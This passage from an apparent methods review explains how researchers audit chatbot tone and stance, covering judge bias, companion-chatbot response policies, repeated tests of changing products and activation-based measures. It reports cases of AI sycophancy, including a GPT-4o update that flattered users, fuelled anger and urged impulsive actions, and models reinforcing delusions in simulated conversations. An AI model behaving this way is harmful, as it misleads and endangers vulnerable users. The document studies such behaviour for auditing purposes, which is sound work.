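Comparing languages is also difficult because a judge may read the same manner differently in Hindi than in Russian. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A judge without language bias should have given every translation of a conversation the same labels, since the content was the same. Anthropic still does not rule out some remaining bias. The test covered fewer than half of the study's languages, and translation can alter tone, for instance when the translator must choose between a formal and an informal "you".

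Translating finished conversations tests only the judge. To test the chatbot, a researcher would translate only the user's request and collect new replies. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different impressions of the plan's quality. This is plausible given the logs, but a researcher could test it directly by sending Claude the same plan in both languages.

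### Too few controls and too many

Users choose their model and language, so the groups may differ in ways that task, topic and stated values do not record. For example, "feedback on a business plan" could describe a school exercise or a plan to remortgage a house, and people with more at stake may prefer a particular model.

As a rough calculation, suppose that within each task and topic, replies to risky requests score one standard deviation higher on caution than replies to other requests, whichever model writes them. Risky requests would then have to be 38 percentage points more common in Opus 4.7's conversations than in Sonnet 4.6's to create the whole gap of 0.38, which seems unlikely. But a ten-point difference is quite possible and would produce a gap of 0.10, as large as some of the figures in the table.

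Controlling for user values can cause the opposite problem by removing part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure, because Claude's replies can influence what users write later. For example, a warm reply can lead a user to write more warmly. If users had expressed their values before Claude replied, the control would only make the conversations more alike.

Suppose Sonnet 4.6 is directly 0.20 standard deviations warmer than another model. Its warmth leads an extra 20% of users to express affection or gratitude, which makes Sonnet a further 0.50 standard deviations warmer in those conversations. The full effect of the model is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.30. Comparing only conversations in which users expressed the same values would give 0.20. A researcher can avoid this underestimate by controlling only for values in the user's first message.

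The right control also depends on the question. It makes sense to hold users' values constant when testing whether Claude treats the same request differently in Hindi and English, but not when measuring what replies Hindi speakers actually receive, because those replies depend partly on how they write. The control is also unsuitable for studying how Claude's tone responds to users' values, because it removes the variation being studied.

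### Labelling both sides of companion conversations

Chu and colleagues estimated the response policy itself in their study of companion chatbots. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 553 conversations, and the team kept 145 after removing fictional roleplay and very short exchanges. Another 386 conversations came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1, with a minimal system prompt, over four weeks.

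The team developed its categories over ten rounds of labelling, with 100 turns in each. The resulting taxonomy is paired, with one set of labels for the user's message and another for the reply. For example, the message "The history we learn at school is invented" would be a statement of belief, and the reply "You're right" would be belief agreement. Counting how often the two occur together measures a form of sycophancy that a count of agreeable replies alone would miss. The other reply categories are advice, follow-up questions, validation of feelings, expressions of care, one category that covers boundary-setting, pushback and referral, and one for everything else.

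A judge model labelled the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in separate passes, reading up to four earlier turns for context. It gave each reply only one label, even if the reply did several things, and this matters for the study's main result.

### Two ways to estimate the response policy

The simplest estimate of π(a|s) is a conditional frequency. If users express internal distress 40 times and the chatbot answers 10 of those messages with a question, the estimate is 25%. The weakness of this method is that it gives any kind of reply not yet observed a probability of zero, even if the sample contains only a few user messages of the relevant type.

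Chu and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the chatbot as if it chose replies to earn a reward and works backwards from its replies to the reward. Their version corresponds to three equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

R(s, a) is the reward for giving reply a to input type s. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the user's next message will be of type s′, which the team estimated from the transcripts. V(s′) is the value of reaching that point in the conversation, and γ, set at 0.95, gives later turns slightly less weight. The first equation sums over the possible next messages, and the second sums over the kinds of reply. Replies with a higher Q get a higher probability.

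The software adjusts R until the resulting policy matches the observed replies, with a small penalty for large rewards. When examples are few, the penalty pulls the estimate towards an even split, about 14% for each of seven kinds of reply. Chu and colleagues therefore did not test differences between groups of users when either group had fewer than 20 messages of a given type. The "reward" is only a device for fitting the data, and they state that it does not show what the developer trained the model to do.

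The team tested each method by predicting replies in conversations it had held back. Overall, inverse reinforcement learning and smoothed frequencies (which avoid zeros) did almost equally well, and the typical probabilities they gave to the actual reply differed by at most about 2%. But for statements of belief on Character.AI, where there were only 32 examples to learn from, inverse reinforcement learning gave the actual reply about three times the probability that smoothed frequencies did. Taking the chatbot's previous reply into account improved the predictions far more than the choice of method did, so most studies would gain more from recording that reply than from replacing a table of frequencies with a more complex method.

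GPT-4.1 answered internal distress with advice an estimated 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. These figures do not isolate the effect of the chatbot, because one group of people joined a study and the others chose which private conversations to donate. The Character.AI transcripts also involved 112 different characters.

Comparisons between groups of users provide even weaker evidence. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 appeared to ask fewer questions when people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness described external distress. But they made 518 comparisons, which they call exploratory. Only five differences remained significant after the strictest correction, and all five were between conversations about different subjects rather than between groups of users.

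### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

To look for change over time, the team estimated a separate policy for each week and fitted a straight line to the four estimates. The table gives the slopes for distressed users, in percentage points per week. An asterisk marks slopes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Kind of reply | Internal distress | External distress |
|---|---|---|
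| Follow-up question | −8.3* | −6.5* |
| Boundary-setting, pushback or referral | +3.7* | +0.4 |
| Expression of care | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| Advice | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| Validation of feelings | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Belief agreement | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Everything else | +0.6 | −0.1 |

A fall of 8.3 points a week (0.083 as a probability) is about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Chu and colleagues repeated the analysis using simple frequencies for each person, which allows for stable differences between people. The decline after external distress was still clear, at 9.3 points a week. The decline after internal distress was 5.6 points a week and no longer significant (corrected p = 0.11). The repeat analysis did not estimate the rise in boundary-setting and referral after internal distress. The best-supported result is that, over time, GPT-4.1 gave fewer replies labelled as questions to people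 whose distress had an outside cause. The larger slope for internal distress in the original analysis is less certain, partly because such messages were rare.

Because each reply got only one label, part of the drop in questions may also be an effect of the labeling. A reply that both asked a question and suggested outside help counted only in the combined category. If GPT-4.1 had begun to add such suggestions to its questions, the first row would have fallen and the second would have risen even if it asked just as many questions. This could explain at most 3.7 points of the 8.3-point drop after internal distress, and almost none of the drop after external distress, where the combined category hardly grew. A separate yes-or-no label for "asks a question" would remove this uncertainty.

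The low recall for the combined category limits what the study shows about pushback. When a second judge model sorted the replies in that category, boundary-setting accounted for 55% of its growth, referral for 37% and pushback for only 8%. This breakdown covers replies to all messages, not just distressed ones, and includes only 21 replies from the first week. When the team compared the first weeks with the last weeks instead, pushback's share was 23%.

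The second judge also saw only the replies that the first judge had put in the category, about a third of those that people would have put there. The first judge labeled many of the others as validation. It may have missed more pushback than referral, because a referral often names a doctor or a helpline, while pushback can be a gentle suggestion to see things differently. The claim that pushback barely increased is therefore much less convincing than the claim that referral and boundary-setting increased. The latter is fairly convincing because the combined category also grew under other labels.

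### Holding the first week's mix fixed

To hold the mix fixed, Chu and colleagues applied the first week's mix to every later week:

Fixed-mix rate in week t = Σ p₁(s) × πₜ(a|s)

Suppose that 30% of messages in week 1 express distress, and that the chatbot responds with a question to 50% of these and 20% of the others. The overall rate of questions is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 20% = 29%. By week 4, 20% of messages express distress, and the chatbot responds to 45% of those with a question. The rate for other messages is still 20%, so the overall rate is 0.20 × 45% + 0.80 × 20% = 25%. With week 1's mix of messages, it would be 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 20% = 27.5%. The overall rate therefore falls by 4 percentage points, but by 1.5 points when the mix is held fixed.

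In the GPT-4.1 data, the weekly mix of input types hardly changed. Holding the mix fixed therefore left 97% of the rise in boundary-setting, pushback and referral, and all of the decline in questions.

The check cannot detect whether distress within an input type was more severe in one week than in another, and more severe distress might make a referral more appropriate. To test for this, people could rate the severity of each message without knowing which week it came from.

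GPT-4.1's memory of earlier sessions is another possible explanation, and a fairly harmless one. By the fourth week, the chatbot had less need to ask who someone's sister was or how long a problem had lasted. Holding the mix of messages constant does not control for this. The team could have tested this explanation by giving half of the participants a chatbot without memory.

Dropout could also have affected the average. One conversation per person per week would have produced 440 transcripts, but there were 386. If the people who left had been receiving more questions than the others, the average would have fallen even if the chatbot's replies to each person had not changed. For external distress, the separate analysis that allowed for differences between people reduces this concern.

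### A care assistant with planned sessions

Researchers have more control over the inputs when they plan the purpose of each conversation in advance. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 80 older adults a voice assistant called ARC, built on a version of GPT-4o. Over three days, the participants completed 473 sessions of six types, each with a written protocol. In a session about the past, for example, ARC was supposed to guide the person through recall and reflection.

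The protocol provides a standard that ordinary logs lack. The team could check whether ARC had delivered each required part of a session and, separately, whether it had done things it was not supposed to do. ARC's main fault was leaving out required parts, so an analysis that looked only for inappropriate replies would have missed most of the problem.

Planning sessions by type also lets researchers compare the types without users' choices determining the mix. The comparison still needs care because some protocols may have more required parts that could be left out.

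### What outside researchers can obtain

Companies hold the largest conversation logs and rarely let outsiders use them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received counts and summaries but did not see the conversations.

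Anthropic could review the groups' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. It removed or edited summaries covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each project, and later published the results the groups had received.

This arrangement would let an outside group build a rough table of how Claude responds to different disclosures. One multiple-choice question could cover what the user disclosed and another how the assistant responded, and the table would show the count for each combination of answers. However, the answers describe whole conversations, so the table would not show whether a referral came before or after a disclosure of distress. The system also drops combinations with too few users, which would leave gaps for rare but serious messages. Each project gets a new random sample, so nobody outside the company can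 follow the same users from week to week, as the four-week study did.

Outsiders also can't check Claude's labels against the conversations, so the wording of the questions is especially important. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none. If asked "How did the assistant disengage from the user?", Claude would report disengagement in every conversation unless the options included "it did not". The groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before the final run.

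Anyone can read and relabel the conversations in public collections such as WildChat and ShareChat, but the people in them may be unusual. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat to follow up an experiment in which a language model played users with five political identities. The researchers set each simulated user's politics in advance, but with WildChat they had to consider who talks about politics with a chatbot and whether the chatbot could infer a user's views. If it could not, a balanced reply would not show that it treats people of different political views alike.

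## Repeated tests of the same product over time

Users write different messages every month, so researchers can't tell directly from a conversation log whether the chatbot has changed. In a fixed-prompt audit, the researcher writes a set of messages, sends the same set to a product on a schedule, and compares the replies. The share of each input type stays the same, so the mix part of Kitagawa's formula is zero. If the average score of the replies changes by more than run-to-run variation, the product or the scoring has changed.

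That leaves at least six possible causes.

| What can change | Effect on the replies | How to control or detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A different model answers under the same product name | Test a dated version alongside the product |
| System prompt | New hidden instructions alter tone or stance | Compare the app with direct access to the model |
| Router | Some messages go to another model | Repeat each message and record any model name shown |
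| Memory | Notes from earlier chats enter the model's input | Use temporary chats |
| Web search | The model reads different pages | Switch search off, or save the pages |
| Judge | The same reply gets a different score | Rescore old and new replies together |

Direct access means using an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model without going through the app. Some model names in the API, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, refer to a single dated version, which testers call a pinned version. Others, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, are aliases for whichever version the provider currently assigns to them.

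An audit of this kind measures only the chatbot's responses to the messages in its set. If none of those messages comes from a bereaved user, the chatbot could become much colder to bereaved people without affecting the results.

### From GPT-4 in 2023 to a pinned model in 2026

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early comparison, putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. According to Facchini's summary in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and nobody outside OpenAI knew when or how the models had been updated.

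Critics objected that some of the differences were in format, not ability. In the coding test, the June version of GPT-4 tended to surround its code with the marks that a chat window uses to display it. The test ran the whole reply as a program, so the marks could make it fail even if the code was correct. The same problem can arise in an audit of tone if an update adds headings and bullet points and the judge scores them as cold.

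Facchini ran a longer comparison with a pinned version of GPT-4.1, giving it a startup pitch and asking how much to invest while varying the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests, identical to the character, in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that. The test measures the model's stance towards the founder, not the warmth of its replies.

GPT-4.1 gave more money to founders from elite universities in all three tests. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations in September 2025, 0.37 in September 2026 and 0.38 in October 2026. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero over the year and was 0.07 five weeks later. The five-week retest shows how much the results change over a short period. The university gap changed about a tenth as much in those five weeks as it had over the year.

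A joint test of nine such effects indicated that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). None of the nine changes was significant on its own after Facchini grouped the replies by founder name and corrected for the number of tests. There is therefore fairly good evidence that something changed, but it is much less clear which effects did. Facchini did not record the model name returned with each reply in 2025, and so relies on the collection code to identify the earlier model.

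Among the other models, Facchini found no reliable change in DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large over the same five weeks, but the university gap for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini treats this fall as instability because the gap changed almost as much within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Spreading the requests over several days, in random order, would give a better estimate of such swings.

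A pinned version is a useful reference, but not a perfectly fixed one. According to the provider documents that Facchini reviewed, OpenAI changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Anthropic promises that its pinned versions will not change, but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from the promise. Providers can also withdraw a pinned version during a study. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down this version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of its stated six. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, so a tester who ignored the changelog could have compared two models without knowing it.

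### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change under one API name. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar subjects, and the language model Kimi K2 then played a trusting user for 20 turns. The judge, a fixed version of GPT-5, scored four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, and four protective ones, including pushback and referral to help.

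The team compared its results from early October 2025 with those of SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had run the same openings in mid-August. Both tests used the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, harmful behaviours scored about ten times as high as protective ones. In October, protective behaviours scored higher by a roughly similar factor. Two human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller ratio of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of protective behaviours.

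GPT-4o's API scores, which serve as a rough control, were about the same in both months, so a general change in the simulated user or the judge is unlikely to explain the result. But only the opening messages were fixed. The simulated user's later messages depended on GPT-5's replies, so the result shows a change in how whole conversations developed and may overstate the change in the reply to any one message.

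The reversal is also less surprising for an alias than it would be for a pinned version. OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT, so it was supposed to change when the app did. Kirgis and colleagues discovered the change by repeating a benchmark, so they go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a product can change so quickly. Their finding is a good reason to date every result and repeat the test.

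The team also ran the conversations in the ChatGPT app, using temporary chats. The table shows the human graders' average scores per turn, weighted by the strength of each behaviour.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
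| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o referred distressed users to help much more often in the app than through the API, where it almost never did. For GPT-5, the gap in protective behaviours between the app and the API is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The referral scores are more trustworthy than the sycophancy scores, because the graders agreed much more on whether a reply contained a referral (a kappa of 0.73) than on whether it was sycophantic (0.20).

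### Three changes in thirty days

Two tests can show that a product changed, but not when or how many times. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. Each scored the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, rated 15 proposed reforms from 1 to 5, and gave its confidence and a short comment for each. The scores measure stance, and the confidence ratings are related to assertiveness.

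Vasilyev used the consumer apps and opened a new temporary chat each time. Both runs on the same day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed daily. For the 40 actions, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per item, depending on the chatbot. The average difference between runs on consecutive days was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the new order, because one more day of news should hardly affect the verdict on an action taken months or years earlier.

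That explanation is plausible, but the order and the date always changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Repeating Monday's order on Tuesday, alongside a new one, would have made that possible. For most of the chatbots, the increase from one day to the next was at least as large as the drift of 0.06 to 0.14 points over the following 24 days. A researcher who shuffles the items for every test could therefore mistake an order effect for a change in the product. Using the same few orders on every date avoids this and still shows whether the results depend on the order.

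Against this background of slow drift, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services.

| Chatbot | Timing | What changed in the replies | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September to the end | Comments on actions grew from 31 to 90 characters; confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | A renamed option, and a "Think" option that disappeared the next day |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments were 16% longer; reforms scored lower and seemed less contested | It reported a later knowledge cutoff on the same days |
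| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | More scores of zero, more words of doubt, lower confidence | None in its description of itself |

In the middle of the month, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. Its average absolute score for the actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. These scores and the confidence ratings dropped in a single step and stayed at the new level. Fitting a straight line to the whole month would have made Mistral appear to grow gradually more cautious, when the data came from two different systems.

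The other two changes were temporary, so someone who tested the Claude models only on the first and last days would have missed both. A tester who compared Opus only on 15 September and 12 October would have reported that it had become more decisive. Frequent tests are therefore more useful than a few very large ones for finding out when a product changes.

The causes of the Claude changes remain uncertain. Sonnet's reported knowledge cutoff changed on the same days as the style of its replies, which suggests that Anthropic served a different model or configuration, though a reported cutoff doesn't prove which model answered. The two Opus settings changed together, so the cause was probably something they shared. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month. Vasilyev picked out the unusual Opus days after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate a difference.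 However, a comparison of all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it still found significant differences on 11 of 12 measures.

Longer audits have found both sudden and gradual changes. Vasilyev cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. The replies shifted slightly to the right, often when a new model came out, and contained more hedging over time.

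### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as quoted by lennxa, that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week, and the product's name stayed the same throughout.

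OpenAI had tested the update in three ways. It reports that its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who receive the new version with those of other users, and reports that the small number of users in these tests seemed to like the model. Expert testers who tried the model by hand did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some were concerned about the change in tone and style.

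The A/B tests measured whether users liked the replies, and people may like a reply because it flatters them. A model could therefore score better and still have the fault that OpenAI needed to detect. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that its offline evaluations were not "broad or deep enough" to catch the behaviour. Some testers had said the model felt "slightly off", and OpenAI regretted not paying more attention to them.

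A fixed set of messages would have helped only if it included the kinds of messages to which the old and new versions responded differently. For this update, the set might have included 100 messages from angry users who were about to do something rash, such as resigning by email that night. The researcher would have sent them to both versions and counted how often each version encouraged the plan. A set of factual questions could have given the same results for both versions.

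OpenAI also thinks its use of user feedback in training probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect from memory. After the withdrawal, OpenAI announced changes to both training and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Outsiders who measured less flattery in later months could not tell which kind of change was responsible.

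OpenAI now announces some changes in tone. On 10 February 2026, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant under the same name and told users to expect a "more measured and grounded" tone. In May, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made it more natural in everyday conversation. Both updates applied to the app and the API. With dates like these, a researcher can test a specific prediction, such as a drop in warmth on 10 February, instead of searching a year of data for any change.

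### When a change of tone is a change of model

A chatbot's tone can also change within one chat because the product has switched to another model. In early September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the company was testing a router for this purpose. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Turley said that the router selects a model for each message separately and may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a chat touches on emotional subjects.

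Users who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive one reply from it and the next from a model with a different manner. ChatGPT did not notify them of the switch, although Turley said it would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that users who ran their own tests saw switches after harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's persona, not only after signs of acute distress. These tests can help researchers choose messages to study, but they do not show how often the router switched.

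A router complicates experiments with matched prompts. Suppose model A scores 6 out of 7 for warmth with every user and model B scores 4 with every user. If the router sends half of the emotional messages to B and everything else to A, emotional users will get an average warmth of 5 and everyone else will get 6. The product is colder to emotional users, but neither model is, so retraining A to be kinder to them would be the wrong fix.

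Routing may also explain part of the gap that Kirgis and colleagues found between GPT-4o in the app and through the API. They point out that there is no indication that the router operates on API calls to GPT-4o. In the app, GPT-4o scored 7.40 for harmful behaviours, about halfway between its API score and GPT-5's app score. Routing half of the app's replies to GPT-5 would be enough to produce roughly this figure. A different system prompt or safety filter could also produce it, and the graders' scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

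OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the original complaint about switches away from that model no longer applies in the same form. ChatGPT may still switch models when a conversation becomes emotional, and other rules can also change the model. For example, ChatGPT used to move some paying users to a smaller voice model once they reached a usage limit, so its manner could have changed during a long voice conversation because of the length, whatever the user said. OpenAI has since stopped doing this for its Plus and Pro plans.

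Users' tone settings also cause differences in replies. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend or use many emojis, but only if the user wanted it to. Two people comparing replies need to check that their settings match. An auditor should record the settings at every test, since a new default could change the tone for everyone who has never changed them.

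### The model and the way it is served

A researcher can find out how much of a difference comes from the model by running the same model in two products, or two models in the same product. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) makes both kinds of comparison, drawing on about 71,000 pairs, each made up of a forum post and a reply that challenged it. The models usually played the author of the post and could answer the challenge or decline to reply, which is a form of withdrawal.

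In one experiment, the models' input included either the challenge itself or only the fact that someone had replied. Zhang and colleagues call these conditions "visible" and "hidden". Earlier work had attributed the difference between the two conditions to how a model is served. The table shows how often some of the models declined to reply.

| Model | Access | Visible | Hidden | Difference (points) |
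|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Programming tool | 51.3% | 20.0% | +31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | API | 40.5% | 35.4% | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | API | 6.8% | 2.0% | +4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Researchers' own server | 23.6% | 65.9% | −42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Researchers' own server | 23.7% | 32.4% | −8.7 |

Claude declined more often in the visible condition with both kinds of access, but the difference was six times as large in the programming tool. All the closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private, declined more often in the visible condition. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, declined less often there or showed almost no difference.

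Zhang and colleagues call this only an association, and their caution is justified. The open models were much smaller than the closed ones probably are, so size could explain the split. The hidden condition also removed the text of the challenge, so the model had to respond to something it had not read. The experiment therefore compares replies to a known objection with replies to an unknown one, and can't show how a model reacts to an audience.

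The study's evidence on version changes is mixed. On a Reddit forum about building computers, the programming tool's default version of Claude declined 32% of the time, compared with 7% for a pinned newer version. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap of 25 points to a silent change of version. In an appendix, they divide it differently:

- about 2.5 points come from the version;
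- about 12.5 come from the software around the model, such as its tools and message templates;
- about 10 come from the system prompt.

Each sample in this breakdown contained only 40 replies, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so even the order of the three is uncertain. The newer version declined 7% of the time in the programming tool and 8% through the API, so the tool and its prompt made almost no difference to that version. They may have affected only the older one, or the breakdown may mostly reflect noise.

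The comparison between two OpenAI models is clearer because both ran through the API with the same prompts. GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 declined 40.5%. The gap was 50 percentage points on one forum and 3 on another, so an audit of a single forum could have found a large change or almost none.

### Finding the cause of a change

A researcher who suspects that a chatbot has changed can narrow down the cause in four steps, but only if they have saved the old prompts and replies, the dates, the settings and any model name that came with each reply.

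1. Rerun the old prompts. The researcher sends them in the original wording and order, several times each. If the replies match the old ones, the users' messages have probably changed and not the product. If the replies differ by more than the noise floor, a mix change can't be the explanation.
2. Compare the app with a pinned API version. If the app's replies have changed and the pinned version's have not, a general fault in the test or a drift in the judge is unlikely. The cause is then specific to the app, and may be a new model, system prompt, router, memory or search. If both have changed, the researcher should suspect the judge or the provider's infrastructure first.
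3. Clear the memory. The researcher repeats the test in temporary chats or in a new account with the same tone settings. If the change remains, stored notes did not cause it. Switching off web search in a further run does the same for search results.
4. Rescore the old replies with the current judge. The judge should see old and new replies mixed together, without their dates. If the gap remains, a change in the judge did not create it.

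For the second step, the researcher should compare changes and not levels, because the app and the API may have differed from the start. If A is the average score in the app and P is the average for the pinned version, the change specific to the app between periods 1 and 2 is

(A₂ − A₁) − (P₂ − P₁)

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Grok 4's website gave scores from 10 to 92 in reply to one prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with an average of 33.2. Two weeks later, the scores were all between 70 and 75, and the average had risen 37.8 points to 71.0. The API's average was 24.8 both times, so a test of the API alone would have missed the change. A post that Elon Musk shared in November mentioned an update to Grok's system prompts, which would fit this pattern, but xAI published no documentation of it.

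The API settings should match the app as closely as possible. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared ChatGPT with API versions of the same models, turning on web search and a high level of reasoning in the API where the app appeared to use them. One remaining difference was that, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, only the app displayed a short introduction before each answer, so a simple word count would have made its replies look longer.

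In this invented example of the steps used together, a researcher finds that a chatbot withdrew from 12% of a fixed set of distressed messages in March and 24% in June. The account was new in March and had no stored memories.

| Replies | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| App, March | 12% | 15% |
| App, June, same account | | 24% |
| App, June, temporary chat | | 20% |
| Pinned API version, March | 10% | 13% |
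| Pinned API version, June | | 13% |

The apparent rise in withdrawal is 12 points, from 12% to 24%. Three of those points come from the change of judge, because the June judge finds withdrawal in 15% of the old replies. Four come from memory, because using a temporary chat lowers the June figure from 24% to 20%. The remaining five are specific to the app, because the pinned version shows no change when the same judge scores both months. Confirming a five-point difference would take about 900 independent replies in each period, or fewer if the researcher pairs replies to the same prompt.

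Repeated tests cannot distinguish a new model from a new system prompt or routing rule, since all three operate inside the app. Timing may help, because a sudden change in replies on the day of an announced model release suggests that the model is the cause. If the same message repeatedly receives two distinct kinds of reply on the same day, a router or an A/B test may be the cause, although one model can also produce both kinds by chance. Only the operator's records can confirm the cause, so an outside researcher without them should report that the product changed and leave the cause open.

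## Measurements inside the model

All the measurements so far use the text that a chatbot sends or receives. Anyone who runs the model can also examine the numbers it computes to produce its replies. These numbers sometimes show a change that the replies do not, but it is often harder to tell what they measure.

### Directions and projections

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A real list contains thousands of numbers, but a list of two is enough to show how researchers use activations.

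Suppose that the activations average (4, 3) over a model's warm replies and (1, −1) over its cold ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, 4), which is the direction from cold to warm. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new reply with activations h, the researcher calculates its projection onto this direction:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂

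A reply with activations (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The warm average scores 4.8 and the cold average −0.2, so this reply is 44% of the way from cold to warm. A reply at (−2, 4) also scores 2.0, although its activations are very different, because the projection ignores differences at right angles to the direction.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published an automated method for finding such directions, which they called persona vectors. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts the method, describes the original steps. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions, 20 for finding the direction and 20 for testing it. For warmth, one prompt in a pair might ask for affectionate replies and the other for cold ones. The model under study answers each of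 the 20 questions for finding the direction ten times under each prompt, which gives 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 replies of each kind. A judge model discards replies that don't show what the prompt asked for, since a model told to be cold may stay polite. The researcher then averages the activations over the remaining replies of each kind and subtracts one average from the other to get the direction.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that this method requires only a plain-language description of the trait and that monitoring is one of its uses. Further replies can be scored without a judge, but the judge's mistakes can still affect the direction by affecting which examples are chosen.

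A projection that rises with warmth may be only a by-product of it. Researchers test for a causal role by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. If the replies become warmer, the direction influences tone.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* uses the same kind of subtraction to measure how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. The team studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, with five system prompts for each, and 240 questions meant to bring out a character's attitudes. Every model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model picked out the replies that played the role fully, and the team averaged their activations at a middle layer. They did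 the same for 1,200 replies that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

axis = average for the default assistant − average across the roles

The team also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without specifying which end was the assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles like analyst and reviewer. Its similarity to the axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. So the difference between the assistant and other characters is a major one inside these models, and the researchers' choice of subtraction did not create it.

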